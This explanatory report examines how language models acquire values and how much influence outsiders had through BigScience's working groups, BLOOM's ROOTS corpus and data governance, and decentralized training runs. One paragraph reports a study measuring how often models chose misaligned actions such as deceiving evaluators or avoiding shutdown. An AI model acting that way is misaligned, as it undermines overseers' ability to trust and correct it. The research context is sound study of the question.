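# Who shapes a model's values: BigScience's participatory governance and compute-only decentralized training

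## How a language model acquires values, and two ways of involving outsiders

Participatory governance and decentralized training are two ways of involving people outside the developer in making a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In participatory governance, outsiders help decide matters such as which texts the model learns from and what its licence forbids. In decentralized training, they lend the processors that do the computing. BigScience, an open research workshop that ran in 2021 and 2022, used participatory governance to produce the model BLOOM. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on lent processors and released it in November 2024, and several groups have since trained larger models in a similar way. People working on both approaches describe their work as democratizing AI.

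Whether such arrangements give outsiders any influence over a model's values depends on where those values come from. Here, "values" means the leanings visible in a model's output: which side of a disputed question its answers favour, which requests it refuses, and which languages and viewpoints it represents well. Using the word does not imply that the model believes anything. Developers set these leanings, often without meaning to, at a few decision points, where someone makes a choice that can alter the model's behaviour or its use.

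### Where the values come from

The developer first chooses the corpus, the text the model will learn from, and sets each source's share in a data mix. For INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect chose 55% FineWeb-Edu (web pages filtered for educational content), 20% from two broader web collections, 20% computer code and 5% mathematical text. All three web collections are in English, which does much to determine whom the model can serve well.

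Training data can also lean politically. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and sorted the documents by political leaning. Most were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. They then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' answers correlated strongly with the stances in the data (r = 0.88), though a correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the documents caused the answers. The study also found that different pretraining corpora take very similar positions, so a developer who swaps one standard web collection for another may shift the model's politics very little.

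Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model starts as billions of arbitrary numbers, called weights. Software feeds it passages from the corpus, checks the probability it gave each next token (a word or piece of a word), and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Training minimizes the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). That formula has no term for values, so the model acquires them from the text. How much of a particular kind of text it sees, and when, can matter a great deal.

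Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, showed that training text about AI affects a model's behavior. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only that text, and tested each on scenarios with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the corpus lowered that to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. The researchers had written those documents around the test scenarios, but the rate fell just as steeply, from 40% to 6%, on other scenarios with no matching documents. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only in the last tenth of this training. Whoever controls the text late in a run can therefore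 still change how the model behaves, at least on multiple-choice questions put to a fairly small model.

A pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Instruction tuning trains it to be a better one, usually in two steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests and answers, using the same arithmetic as pretraining. Preference optimization then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better kind. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small Llama 3 model on two different sets of examples and asked them value-laden questions throughout training. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training on real conversations between people and a chatbot raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the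 first tenth of training. Training on a synthetic set of everyday tasks left that probability almost unchanged but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15, although nobody had assembled those tasks to teach a view on immigration.

Preference optimization, by contrast, usually changed these leanings little. Bhatia and colleagues traced this to the standard datasets, in which the better and worse answers tend to express the same values. When they built pairs whose answers expressed contrasting values, the model's stances shifted. It is hard to say which stage matters most. Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining out of their experiments, while Ceron and colleagues found political stances in most models before any instruction tuning. Tice and colleagues come closest to an answer, because they put all their models through identical instruction tuning. When prompted to be helpful,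 honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Evaluation does not change a model's weights, but it determines which faults the developers notice and correct. The main comparison of the pretrained model with its rivals in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) uses seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. None of the seven would reveal a political slant or a language the model handles badly. BigScience's volunteers set up a working group for fairness evaluation (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022).

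The last decisions are who gets the weights and under what licence. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) recall in *Democratising AI* that Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and that somebody leaked them a week later. A licence applies to people who obtained the weights lawfully. Prime Intellect (2024) released INTELLECT-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no list of banned uses, whereas BigScience wrote a Responsible AI License for BLOOM, which lets anyone use the model but forbids certain uses. These licences can affect how people use the models, but they don't change the models' answers.

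### Two forms of outside involvement

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and representatives of two French public computing bodies. Stéphane Requena represented GENCI, which built the supercomputer Jean Zay, and Pierre-François Lavallée represented IDRIS, which operates it. The project started in January 2021 as a request for computing time on Jean Zay, which the French state supplied. Its stated purpose was to let a wider range of people define and examine a model of a size that only well-funded private laboratories had been training. More than 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them. The participants, most of them unpaid, organized themselves into about thirty working groups and contributed expertise and opinions. The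 closing workshop took place on 27 May 2022, and the model, BLOOM, was released in early July and could handle 46 languages.

In decentralized training, the processors belong to many owners. Jaghouar and colleagues (2024) describe INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens. Its machines came from 30 independent providers on three continents, with at most 14 nodes (groups of processors) running at once. The published list of contributors includes companies such as Hugging Face and pseudonyms such as "superchillen" and "toptickcrypto". Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the company's Psyche network, which pools underused hardware and coordinates it through the Solana blockchain, a shared public ledger. Psyche's test run produced Consilience, a model of 40 billion weights.

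Accounts differ on how open these runs were. At the launch of INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute computing power through its platform, yet Lidin and colleagues class both INTELLECT-1 and Consilience as "whitelisted", meaning contributors needed approval. Their own Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, had no whitelist. Neither did Pluralis-8B, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* was trained over 40 days on 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards. But a single component called the Authorizer still checked each newcomer's software and assigned the machine its place in the Pluralis-8B run.

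A company can also spread training over several of its own sites, but this differs from decentralized training. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) criticize policy debates for confusing the two and propose separate terms. Distributed training uses physically distant pools of computing power under a central coordinator, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralized training uses computing power contributed by a community, with no central coordinator.

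Read strictly, that definition excludes INTELLECT-1, which Kryś and colleagues give as their example of decentralized training. Arcee AI, which worked on the model's instruction tuning, credits Prime Intellect with coordinating the run. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by the time they wrote. "Decentralized" here therefore means, more loosely, that many independent owners contribute hardware, though a coordinator may still direct the run.

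Kryś and colleagues identify two sources of central control: a server that synchronizes the copies of the model and an organization that assigns and monitors the work. The choice of data and objective affects a model's values more than either. Engineers could remove every central server and still train the model on a corpus that one company had picked.

### What would count as influence

An outsider is anyone not employed by the organization that starts and runs the project, such as a volunteer researcher, a speaker of one of the languages in the data, or someone who lends a graphics card. Outsiders influenced a model if they had a say in a decision, their say changed the decision, and the decision changed the model or its use. They can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, volunteers might persuade a developer to replace one English web collection with another, but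 Ceron and colleagues' evidence suggests that the model's political leanings might stay much the same. Volunteers who help assemble pairs of answers for preference optimization might also have little effect on the model's values, unless the answers in each pair express different values.

Participation can also give people more or less power. Sherry Arnstein, in *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), ranked on eight rungs the ways in which American officials involved poor residents in urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. Arnstein does not count the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials use them to win residents' support or correct their attitudes. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism, since residents may hear, speak and even advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents have real power only on the top three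 rungs. In partnership they can negotiate with officials, and under delegated power and citizen control they hold most of the decision-making seats or manage the programme themselves.

Arnstein describes two cases of consultation with different outcomes. In New Haven, officials asked about 300 residents to raise their hands if they favoured a health clinic, which was part of a proposal that residents had not helped write. In Denver, planners had assumed that people overcharged by local shopkeepers needed consumer education. Residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The Denver residents changed the decision although they had no power to insist on it. Arnstein's ladder therefore grades the influence outsiders can count on, which can differ from what they achieve. Arnstein also warned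 that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc, and the same is true of BigScience's thousand volunteers.

People who cannot get a hearing may still be able to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways of putting pressure on an organization, which he called voice (arguing for change from within) and exit (taking one's business or labour elsewhere). Exit requires no meetings or persuasion, but it gives the organization little information about what was wrong, and it hurts only if the organization needed whoever left. The owner of a graphics card can switch it off at any time, but training continued through 607 machine departures during the Pluralis-8B run.

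Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratizing" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help develop it, spreading its profits, and spreading influence over decisions about all of these. They say the first three mostly amount to making something more widely available. They give priority to the fourth, which they call the democratization of governance, because a public with real influence might choose to restrict access.

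Decentralized training widens development because more people supply what training needs. Releasing the weights widens use. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, hopes to spread profits too, through a design in which no participant ever holds the whole model and its value stays with the network that trained it. Widening governance would require letting contributors change some decision about the model. If they receive only a public dashboard showing the run's progress, they are no higher than the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder and can exert pressure only by leaving.

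BigScience appears to have given participants a stronger role. Seger and colleagues list it under development, but Akiki and colleagues describe a consensus process meant to address the concerns of everyone affected by a decision before the project moved on. If it worked that way, volunteers reached at least partnership and had a share in governance. But the project had no legal existence of its own, and when seeking consensus conflicted with a deadline, Hugging Face often stepped in with staff or other resources. Volunteers also select themselves, which Seger and colleagues think gives a participatory process only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. Whether BigScience's volunteers were partners or only advisers depends on who made the final decision when a working group could not agree.

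## BigScience's working groups and how they reached decisions

Hugging Face made the final decision when BigScience's volunteers could not agree. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers from 14 open language-model projects, including BigScience, for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. They report that the company's chief scientific officer held final authority over decisions. This was Thomas Wolf, one of the three people whose talks had led to the project. How much his authority mattered depends on how often it was needed, and the working groups had their own procedure for settling questions before they reached him.

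### Joining, chairing and starting a group

BigScience was open to researchers rather than to the general public. In BigScience's *Working Groups*, a shared online document that was also the sign-up sheet, the organizers invited people who published research as part of their jobs, in universities or companies, and professionals with expertise relevant to the project's social aspects. Speaking one of BLOOM's future languages did not by itself meet either condition. The organizers warned that the workshop was a poor place to learn about AI because it had no mentoring programme, and they pointed enthusiasts to a mailing list for public events.

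Everyone who joined became an adviser by default, which meant reading a newsletter every two weeks and sending comments. Newcomers who wanted to do more looked through the list of groups and added their names under "current members" as a suggested edit, which alerted the organizers. The organizers encouraged people to join several groups so that information would travel between them. People could also take a lighter role, helping to build the dataset or the software by following guidelines that a group had written.

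Volunteers for chair also started by typing their names into the document, but they were then vetted, and existing chairs could give their opinion of additional ones. If nobody volunteered, the organization working group approached suitable people, and it voted when it had to choose between candidates. Wolf in particular could ask a candidate to withdraw, or a chair to step down, if they were not doing the work the role required. The organizers acknowledged in advance "a certain degree of arbitrariness" and put the project's success above anyone's wish to lead. The organization group listed 16 members, at least three of whom, including Wolf, worked for Hugging Face.

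Chairs organized their group's decisions, wrote its regular summaries and enforced the code of conduct. If nobody else was active, they also had to complete a bare-bones version of the group's task. For the dataset groups, the suggested fallback was to gather text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Without volunteers' work on the datasets, BLOOM would therefore have been trained on much the same web text that other developers used.

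Participants started a group by copying a template and describing the group's scope. The organizers had drawn up ten groups before the launch event in May 2021, based on the interests of the people already involved. The number grew to thirty, partly because existing groups split. The dataset effort split into governance, sourcing and tooling, with further groups for legal scholarship and privacy, and the modelling group split into task forces. Other groups, such as those on biomedical and historical texts, pursued their members' own research interests. A proposal could also fail because nobody joined. A proposed group on code-mixing, in which speakers combine languages such as Hindi and English, has no members or chairs listed.

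### The consensus procedure

Akiki and colleagues describe a procedure that put written discussion first, so that people could take part without being online at the same time. Members raised questions in their group's channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, or in comments on a shared document. By default, participants could read all of the project's working documents, but they could edit only those of their own group. Chairs had to make sure that people in other groups knew about any decision relevant to them, and the chairs of all the groups held a joint call every two weeks. Anyone directly affected or with relevant expertise could raise a concern, and the group had to address every concern before moving on. Many technical choices went through GitHub, a site for developing software, where a contributor submits a change, others comment on it, and someone with the necessary rights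 accepts it.

This rule gave weight to people's stake and knowledge rather than to the number of people on each side. In principle, one Swahili speaker could hold up a decision about Swahili text that a hundred other participants supported. But a group can address a concern without accepting it. Akiki and colleagues mention no veto, and they do not say who judged whether a reply was good enough. If a group could explain why it disagreed and then carry on, the objector had only a right to an answer, which is closer to what Arnstein called consultation than to partnership.

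The rule also protected only people who noticed that a decision was coming. Respondents to a survey at the end of the project rated communication within groups very highly but communication between groups much lower. Subtle points came across better in live meetings than in writing, but meetings were hard to arrange with participants on every continent. To adopt the final ethical charter, the organizers used a questionnaire, which reached people who had no time to debate the wording.

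An interviewee from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models and had members in BigScience, criticized the procedure. The interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that governing BigScience by committee had taken a great deal of work and time, and that a decision meant to guide dozens of people requires compromise more than agreement. EleutherAI's core team welcomes suggestions about its most widely used software but makes the decisions itself.

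### How one group chose BLOOM's design

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Architecture and Scaling group chose the size and internal layout of BLOOM. The group had a fixed budget of 18 weeks on 52 of Jean Zay's nodes, each with eight processors. It set four nodes aside as spares, which left about 1.16 million processor-hours.

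The group first tested design options on small models of 1.3 billion weights, scoring each by its average accuracy on 27 language tasks. One test compared ways of representing word order. A model with no such mechanism scored 41.2%. Two established methods scored 41.5% and 41.7%, and a newer one, ALiBi, scored 43.7%, so BLOOM used ALiBi. Ofir Press of the University of Washington, one of ALiBi's inventors, was a member of the group, though the paper does not say who proposed testing it.

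Another test compared two activation functions, the formulas that a layer applies to the numbers passing through it. SwiGLU scored slightly better than the more usual GELU, 42.95% against 42.79%, but it seemed to run more slowly, so the group chose GELU for BLOOM. Further tests showed that the slowdown came mainly from a layer size poorly suited to the chips, and the group therefore recommended SwiGLU for future models.

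Size was the larger question. The cost of training is roughly

C = 6ND,

where C is the number of calculations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model reads. With C fixed, a bigger model has to read less text. The group's measurements on English-only models pointed to 392 billion weights and 165 billion tokens. The group decided instead on 300 to 400 billion tokens, partly so that languages with little text in the corpus would not get too few of them, and this limited the model to between 160 and 200 billion weights. Concern for smaller languages thus helped to make BLOOM less than half the size that the English measurements favoured. Other researchers soon concluded that a budget like this was better spent on about 50 billion weights and a trillion tokens, which is further in the same direction, but BigScience did not have that much good multilingual text.

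The group then timed 20 layouts and shortlisted three. It rejected one because its attention heads (the components that relate words to one another) were much larger than in other published models. It chose the faster of the remaining two, by a margin of 3%, although that layout should have had more layers according to a theoretical rule. BigScience began training the model, with 176 billion weights in 70 layers, on 11 March 2022. The engineers publicly posted its specification, their discussions and hourly logs on the GitHub page for BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*.

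People outside Hugging Face clearly had a say in this decision. Eight of the paper's 19 authors, including four of the five lead authors, list Hugging Face as their affiliation, but the two people who supervised the work came from LightOn and the Allen Institute for AI. The paper reports measurements and reasons but no objections or votes. Measurement probably made consensus easier, since people who accept a test can use its scores to settle disagreements, though their preferences still affect which test they choose. The group compared ALiBi and the other design choices on models trained and tested in English, although BLOOM was meant to handle 46 languages.

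Most of these choices have little to do with values. ALiBi affects how well a model keeps track of word order, and nothing suggests that it makes the answers more or less liberal. The token target is an exception because it affected how well the model could learn its smaller languages. It followed from BigScience's initial commitment to many languages, though in the group's tests, training on 13 languages instead of one lowered the average English score from 41.7% to 38.6%. A working group arguing about which texts are harmful, or whose dialect counts as correct, would have no such score to rely on.

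### Who took part

The organizers first sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations, then issued an open call that brought in about 1,000 people. In an interview with Linåker and colleagues, someone from BigScience described looking beyond personal contacts for people in regions missing from the project, such as South America, and writing to them individually where possible.

The number of participants depends on who is counted. Linåker and colleagues report more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organizations. Akiki and colleagues could trace the contributions of 365 people, roughly 30% of those who registered. They established where 308 of the 365 lived, and found them in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. Akiki's team names Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana as the African countries but does not say how many people lived in each. Because the data record residence,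 a Nigerian linguist working in Paris would be counted under France.

A traceable contribution is also a poor measure of influence. The 365 would include someone who cleaned text according to a group's instructions but might omit someone who talked the group out of a bad idea.

Only 24 people, about 2% of those registered, replied to the closing survey. Most had a background in computer science, often combined with another subject such as linguistics or law, and most said they had worked mainly with other computer scientists. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists a wider range of professions among the people who registered, including anthropologists, philosophers and lawyers. Either these specialists did not answer the survey or they worked in a few groups of their own.

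Those who replied praised the project's openness, and almost 70% said they would join a follow-up, with nobody ruling it out. They complained that English dominated and that it was hard to get oriented after joining late, when groups and channels had multiplied. Asked what to do differently, most wanted more steering, a chance to join earlier and more money. The praise is weak evidence, because people who had given up in frustration were unlikely to fill in a survey at the end. The request for steering is more telling, because it came from people who were satisfied overall.

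Neither the survey nor the map shows whom the participants represented. Participants were self-selected, and they had a research job or relevant profession, some spare time and enough English to follow the discussion. A Vietnamese engineer could tell a working group a lot about Vietnamese text but had no mandate from other Vietnamese speakers.

### Where consensus gave way

A deadline limited how long BigScience's working groups could spend reaching consensus. Akiki and colleagues explain that the groups should first have settled how to govern the data, then identified sources, prepared the text and analysed it, and finally used the analysis to improve the governance. But the corpus had to be ready when the project's time on Jean Zay began, so the groups did as much as they could in parallel, "with more or less success". For instance, the data governance group could not fully establish its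 planned international body before training started. A group that finished deliberating after that could not have influenced what the model was trained on.

The organizers also considered making BigScience a legal entity that could raise money and hire staff, but setting one up would have taken too long. Because BigScience stayed informal, employees of technology companies could join as individuals without asking several layers of management, although cautious legal departments made this harder at some companies. But BigScience could not pay its contributors or buy licences for text. It depended on people's motivation and the time their other obligations left them.

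Most of Hugging Face's employees took part in BigScience, according to Linåker and colleagues, and between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full-time. Two employees served as programme managers, one of them full-time, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without the company's resources. The company also controlled much of the practical access. Volunteers joined its Slack as guests, and only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of the Jean Zay supercomputer. Strict national rules meant that joining the engineering group did not give people direct access to Jean Zay, though IDRIS's Pierre-François Lavallée was on the group's membership list.

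Hugging Face therefore had power without having to overrule anyone. Whoever is working on the day of a deadline tends to settle any question still open, and salaried staff are more likely to be working then than volunteers with other jobs. The company had also helped to set the agenda. Before there were any working groups, Wolf's early talks with GENCI and IDRIS had quickly converged on training a very large language model, of around 100 billion weights. Nobody asked the volunteers whether to build such a model, though they could argue about how to do it.

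Within those bounds they had real influence. Any three participants fluent in a language could add it to the corpus if they took responsibility for its texts, and participants could set up groups that the organizers had not thought of. In reviewing earlier research, Linåker and colleagues cite BigScience as an example of informal, decentralized governance, but their own findings place decision-making power with Hugging Face. Both descriptions are fair, because the groups ran their own affairs from day to day while the company kept the power to decide if they failed. On Arnstein's ladder, most volunteers would therefore rank as advisers, even though their advice was often followed.

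### Criticisms of participatory AI

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn against "participation-washing" and projects that exploit the communities they involve. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They note that work on a neglected language becomes "helicopter research", in which outsiders collect what they need and leave, when a few distant institutions direct and own it.

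BigScience made room for work that did not contribute to the model. The groups on biomedical and historical texts grew into projects of their own, and at events for cataloguing language sources, participants could list whatever was useful to their own research. The workshop led to at least 16 papers, and contributors later took its code and techniques to companies such as Mistral and Cohere. An interviewee from the project told Linåker and colleagues that lessons from BigScience had also shaped Hugging Face's model-hosting site and several of the company's software libraries. This looks like a reasonable exchange for the researchers' unpaid hours, since their careers depend on papers and contacts. The people who had written the texts in the corpus got none of these rewards and could benefit only if the model proved useful to them.

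Participation can also be cosmetic. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues warn that organizations may co-opt it, and ask who should mainly benefit from it. BigScience addressed this kind of worry by contacting grassroots groups, internet advocacy organizations, national libraries and universities while its goals and approach were still under discussion. The organizers chose these groups for their location and expertise. Most agreed to a video call, and those who could not join often suggested a colleague. But the plan for a very large model came before the outreach, so early participants could influence much of the project but could not reject its main idea.

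Participants in BigScience changed the model by adding languages and choosing many of its sources, so their involvement was more than decoration. Akiki and colleagues concede that a few modelling groups, the engineers and a filtered version of an existing web collection would have been enough to train a large multilingual model, which means most of the volunteers were not needed for that narrow goal. The charge of decoration fits better where a group's work did not affect the model, but some of those groups existed specifically so that their members could pursue something else.

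The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) that involving more people in more decisions is the wrong way to make AI democratic. Participation takes time and other resources that people have in unequal amounts, so he would rather improve the democratic quality of the institutions that already make and carry out public decisions. To reduce this inequality, BigScience's organization group sought chairs from different backgrounds and asked what would make the job easier for them. This could widen the range of people leading discussions, but it did not make them answerable to anyone outside the project. A chair living in Kenya, for example, had no mandate from Kenyans and could be removed by Wolf but not by them.

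If Himmelreich is right, GENCI, the French public body that awarded the computing time, was the more democratic place to exercise control. It could have attached conditions to the grant, and French voters have at least indirect influence over it. Most speakers of Yoruba or Vietnamese have none. A working group open to anyone with the right expertise, however unrepresentative, gave them more of a say than a better-governed French agency would have.

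## How BigScience chose and governed its training data

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a corpus of 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Volunteers chose the languages and many of the sources. They had much less control over the amount of text in each language, which depended largely on what people had already put online. For example, ROOTS contains about 90 megabytes of Yoruba text and almost 44 gigabytes of Vietnamese.

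### Choosing the languages

Le Scao and colleagues describe how BigScience chose its languages in three steps. It started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and invited fluent speakers to help. On the advice of language communities, it then expanded its choice of Swahili to the whole Niger-Congo family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, and its choice of Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages of South Asia. Finally, participants fluent in another language could have it included if at least three of them committed to selecting its sources and guiding the processing of its text.

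The organizers asked for this commitment because software can collect text in a language that nobody on the project reads. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that collections made this way often differ greatly from what their makers intended.

Basque and Catalan have far too few speakers to be among the first eight languages, so they were presumably added under the three-person rule. ROOTS contains 2.4 gigabytes of Basque, which has fewer than a million speakers, but only 1.8 gigabytes of Marathi, which has more than 80 million. A few committed people could add a lot of data for a small language. Basque had its own event for collecting sources, and the ROOTS paper has two co-authors who worked at the University of the Basque Country.

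The list has no Russian, German, Japanese, Korean, Italian or Turkish. *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that some of the most widely spoken languages were missing. According to Laurençon and colleagues, the choice of languages depended chiefly on which communities took part, so these six were probably left out because no group took charge of them. A complete lack of speakers is a less likely reason, at least for German and Japanese, since the ROOTS paper lists several co-authors at German universities and a group called Machine Learning Tokyo helped to run one of the collecting events. The rule let people add a language but did not make anyone responsible for checking whether major ones were missing.

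### Finding the sources

The sourcing group wanted people, rather than a web crawler, to choose the texts. It built an online catalogue where anyone could fill in a form describing a newspaper, a radio station, an existing dataset or an organization that held material. Contributors entered who controlled the source, its licence and whether it was likely to contain personal information. Between October and December 2021, BigScience held online hackathons of one to six hours where people filled in the form together. Its partners included Machine Learning Tokyo, LatinX in AI and Masakhane, a community of African researchers who build language technology.

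Forty-one people submitted entries to the catalogue, fewer than the organizers had wanted. Eleven of them answered a survey afterwards, and their answers suggested that most already belonged to BigScience or a partner organization. Three of the eleven had added sources covering almost all of the project's languages, most of which they did not know, so the catalogue was not purely the work of fluent speakers.

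By mid-December the catalogue had 192 entries, and it eventually reached 252, with at least 21 for each language or language group. McMillan-Major and colleagues analysed the first 192. Judging by their counts, the choice of hackathons seems to have affected which varieties of a language the catalogue covered. LatinX in AI helped to run an event for Latin American Spanish, and the catalogue listed 15 Spanish sources from Latin America and the Caribbean against 11 from Europe. Portuguese had no event of its own, and five of its sources came from Europe and two from Latin America, although most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. For Arabic, 13 entries covered the modern standard language and five the classical one, and no other variety had more than two.

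Each catalogue entry identified a possible source of text but did not include the text itself. Of the 29 entries for Niger-Congo languages, 13 named an organization that might have material. More than a third of all entries had no licensing information, and only 13% listed the source as free of personal information.

Volunteers also proposed 456 websites to make the English, Spanish, French and Chinese text more geographically diverse. Homepages from the catalogue brought the total to 614 different sites. BigScience looked for their pages in Common Crawl and found usable text for 539. It then removed duplicates, menus and repetitive pages, and dropped every site with less than 2 megabytes of text left. This left 147 sites, about a quarter of the list. The size limit affected small languages most. Eleven of the 46 languages have less than 2 megabytes in the whole of ROOTS, so a website in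 any of them is unlikely to have passed.

### What the corpus contains

Le Scao and colleagues give the size of each language in ROOTS. The table shows the largest ones and some of the smaller ones.

| Language | Text | Share of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 30.0% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 261 GB | 16.2% |
| French | 208 GB | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175 GB | 10.8% |
| 13 programming languages | 175 GB | 10.8% |
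| Portuguese | 79 GB | 4.9% |
| Arabic | 75 GB | 4.6% |
| Vietnamese | 44 GB | 2.7% |
| Hindi | 25 GB | 1.5% |
| Basque | 2.4 GB | 0.15% |
| 22 sub-Saharan African languages together | 0.43 GB | 0.03% |

Almost half of the 46 natural languages in ROOTS are African, but together they make up only about 0.03% of the text. Swahili and Yoruba account for three quarters of that. The smallest language, Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes of text, less than a short novel. The count of 46 is slightly high because it treats simplified and traditional Chinese as two languages.

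By size, 62% of ROOTS came from sources that the community selected and documented, and 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of text from Common Crawl. Not all of that 62% was chosen carefully. It includes WuDao, a Chinese web crawl that supplied a significant part of the Chinese text. It also includes computer code, which makes up more than a tenth of ROOTS. BigScience copied its list of programming languages from AlphaCode, an earlier code-writing model. A software bug then removed all code except that under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms.

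### Filtering the web text

Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for adding OSCAR. Other large models relied heavily on Common Crawl, and a model trained without it would have been hard to compare with them. BigScience also had about a third less text than its computing budget called for. The project's goal of building a comparable model of a particular size limited how far its volunteers' choice of sources could determine the corpus.

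Volunteers helped decide which parts of OSCAR to keep. BigScience wanted text "written by humans for humans", whatever its subject or grammar. Software measured features such as repetition, the proportion of unusual symbols and the proportion of common function words, which are scarce in pages written to attract search engines. Native speakers of each language looked at examples in a visualization tool and set the cut-off for each measure. BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages for which speakers had done this, and none of those languages is from sub-Saharan Africa. The filters removed 5% of the Basque documents, 17% of the English and 49% of the Bengali.

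The filter for pornographic spam involved a more obvious judgement about values, because it affected whose writing the model was trained on. It counted words from a list, and a badly chosen list can remove much else. Le Scao and colleagues mention an earlier corpus whose block list had also suppressed text by or about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. BigScience therefore asked volunteers to list words typical of pornographic spam in their own language, leave out general terms about sexuality, and accept that some spam would get through.

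BigScience used a cruder method to remove personal information. It ran a script only on OSCAR, the source it considered riskiest, to find and mask patterns that looked like email addresses, phone and card numbers, social media handles and internet addresses. The script did not search for names. Laurençon and colleagues concede that the result was far from exhaustive.

The web text still differed from the rest after filtering. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of the corpus for the phrase "Two Muslims". Many of the passages from OSCAR mentioned violence or terrorism, while those from Wikipedia, academic papers and the websites volunteers had chosen were more varied. The paper also reports at least five OSCAR passages falsely claiming that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. These are spot checks, but they suggest that choosing sources by hand changed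 how the corpus described people as well as which languages it contained.

### The plan for governing the data

While one group collected text, another worked on who should control it. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, set out eight values for the purpose:

- **Inclusion, representation and non-discrimination:** equal access to cultural resources, and language technology that people can use without meeting prejudice.
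- **Autonomy, consent and contestation:** control by people and communities over whether their language data enters public resources.
- **Privacy:** control over who sees one's personal information.
- **Just rewards:** a share in the financial and social benefits that come from one's language and data.
- **Licensing and attribution:** legal control over one's data and the product of one's work.
- **Local knowledge:** priority for local values in local decisions.
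- **Participation:** revision of the values as the people involved give feedback.
- **Beneficence:** a general duty to do no harm.

Three co-leads wrote the planning documents that the list of values grew from, and a working group of about ten people refined the list within the first two months. The group later grew to more than 50 members, and newcomers learned the values when they joined. Jernite and colleagues were aware of the risk in this process and cite a warning that whoever writes a standard first tends to protect their own interests. Participants outside the leadership still influenced the list. Those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia pointed out that others can exploit completely open data, and pressed for the benefits to be shared fairly.

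The design divides responsibility among six kinds of actor. Suppose a radio archive in Senegal has transcripts of Wolof phone-in programmes and will allow their use only for research.

| Actor | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holders | Decide whether to share their data | The station and the people who spoke on air |
| Data providers | Make data available | The archive |
| Data hosts | Store data and control access to it | A Senegalese university |
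| Data modelers | Train models on the data | A laboratory abroad |
| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the others together and supplies standard contracts | An international body with members from each group |
| Data helpers | Advise on rights, regulations and the interests of those affected | A local lawyer and an advocacy group |

The archive first signs a contract with the university. BigScience's template for such contracts, the *Data Provider-Host Agreement*, has a space for restrictions, where the archive would write "research only". The archive could also tick a box allowing the university to share the transcripts only with users who promise not to pass them on. The template rules out fees between the two, so the archive's "just reward" could not be a payment from the university. Jernite and colleagues suggest that a provider might instead require access to whatever the host makes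 from its data, such as a cleaned version.

The university then signs a second contract with the laboratory. This contract must include the archive's research-only condition, any conditions the university adds and a ban on redistribution. Each party must pass on the restrictions it received, a requirement lawyers call flow-down. The laboratory may also have to replace its copy of the data at fixed intervals.

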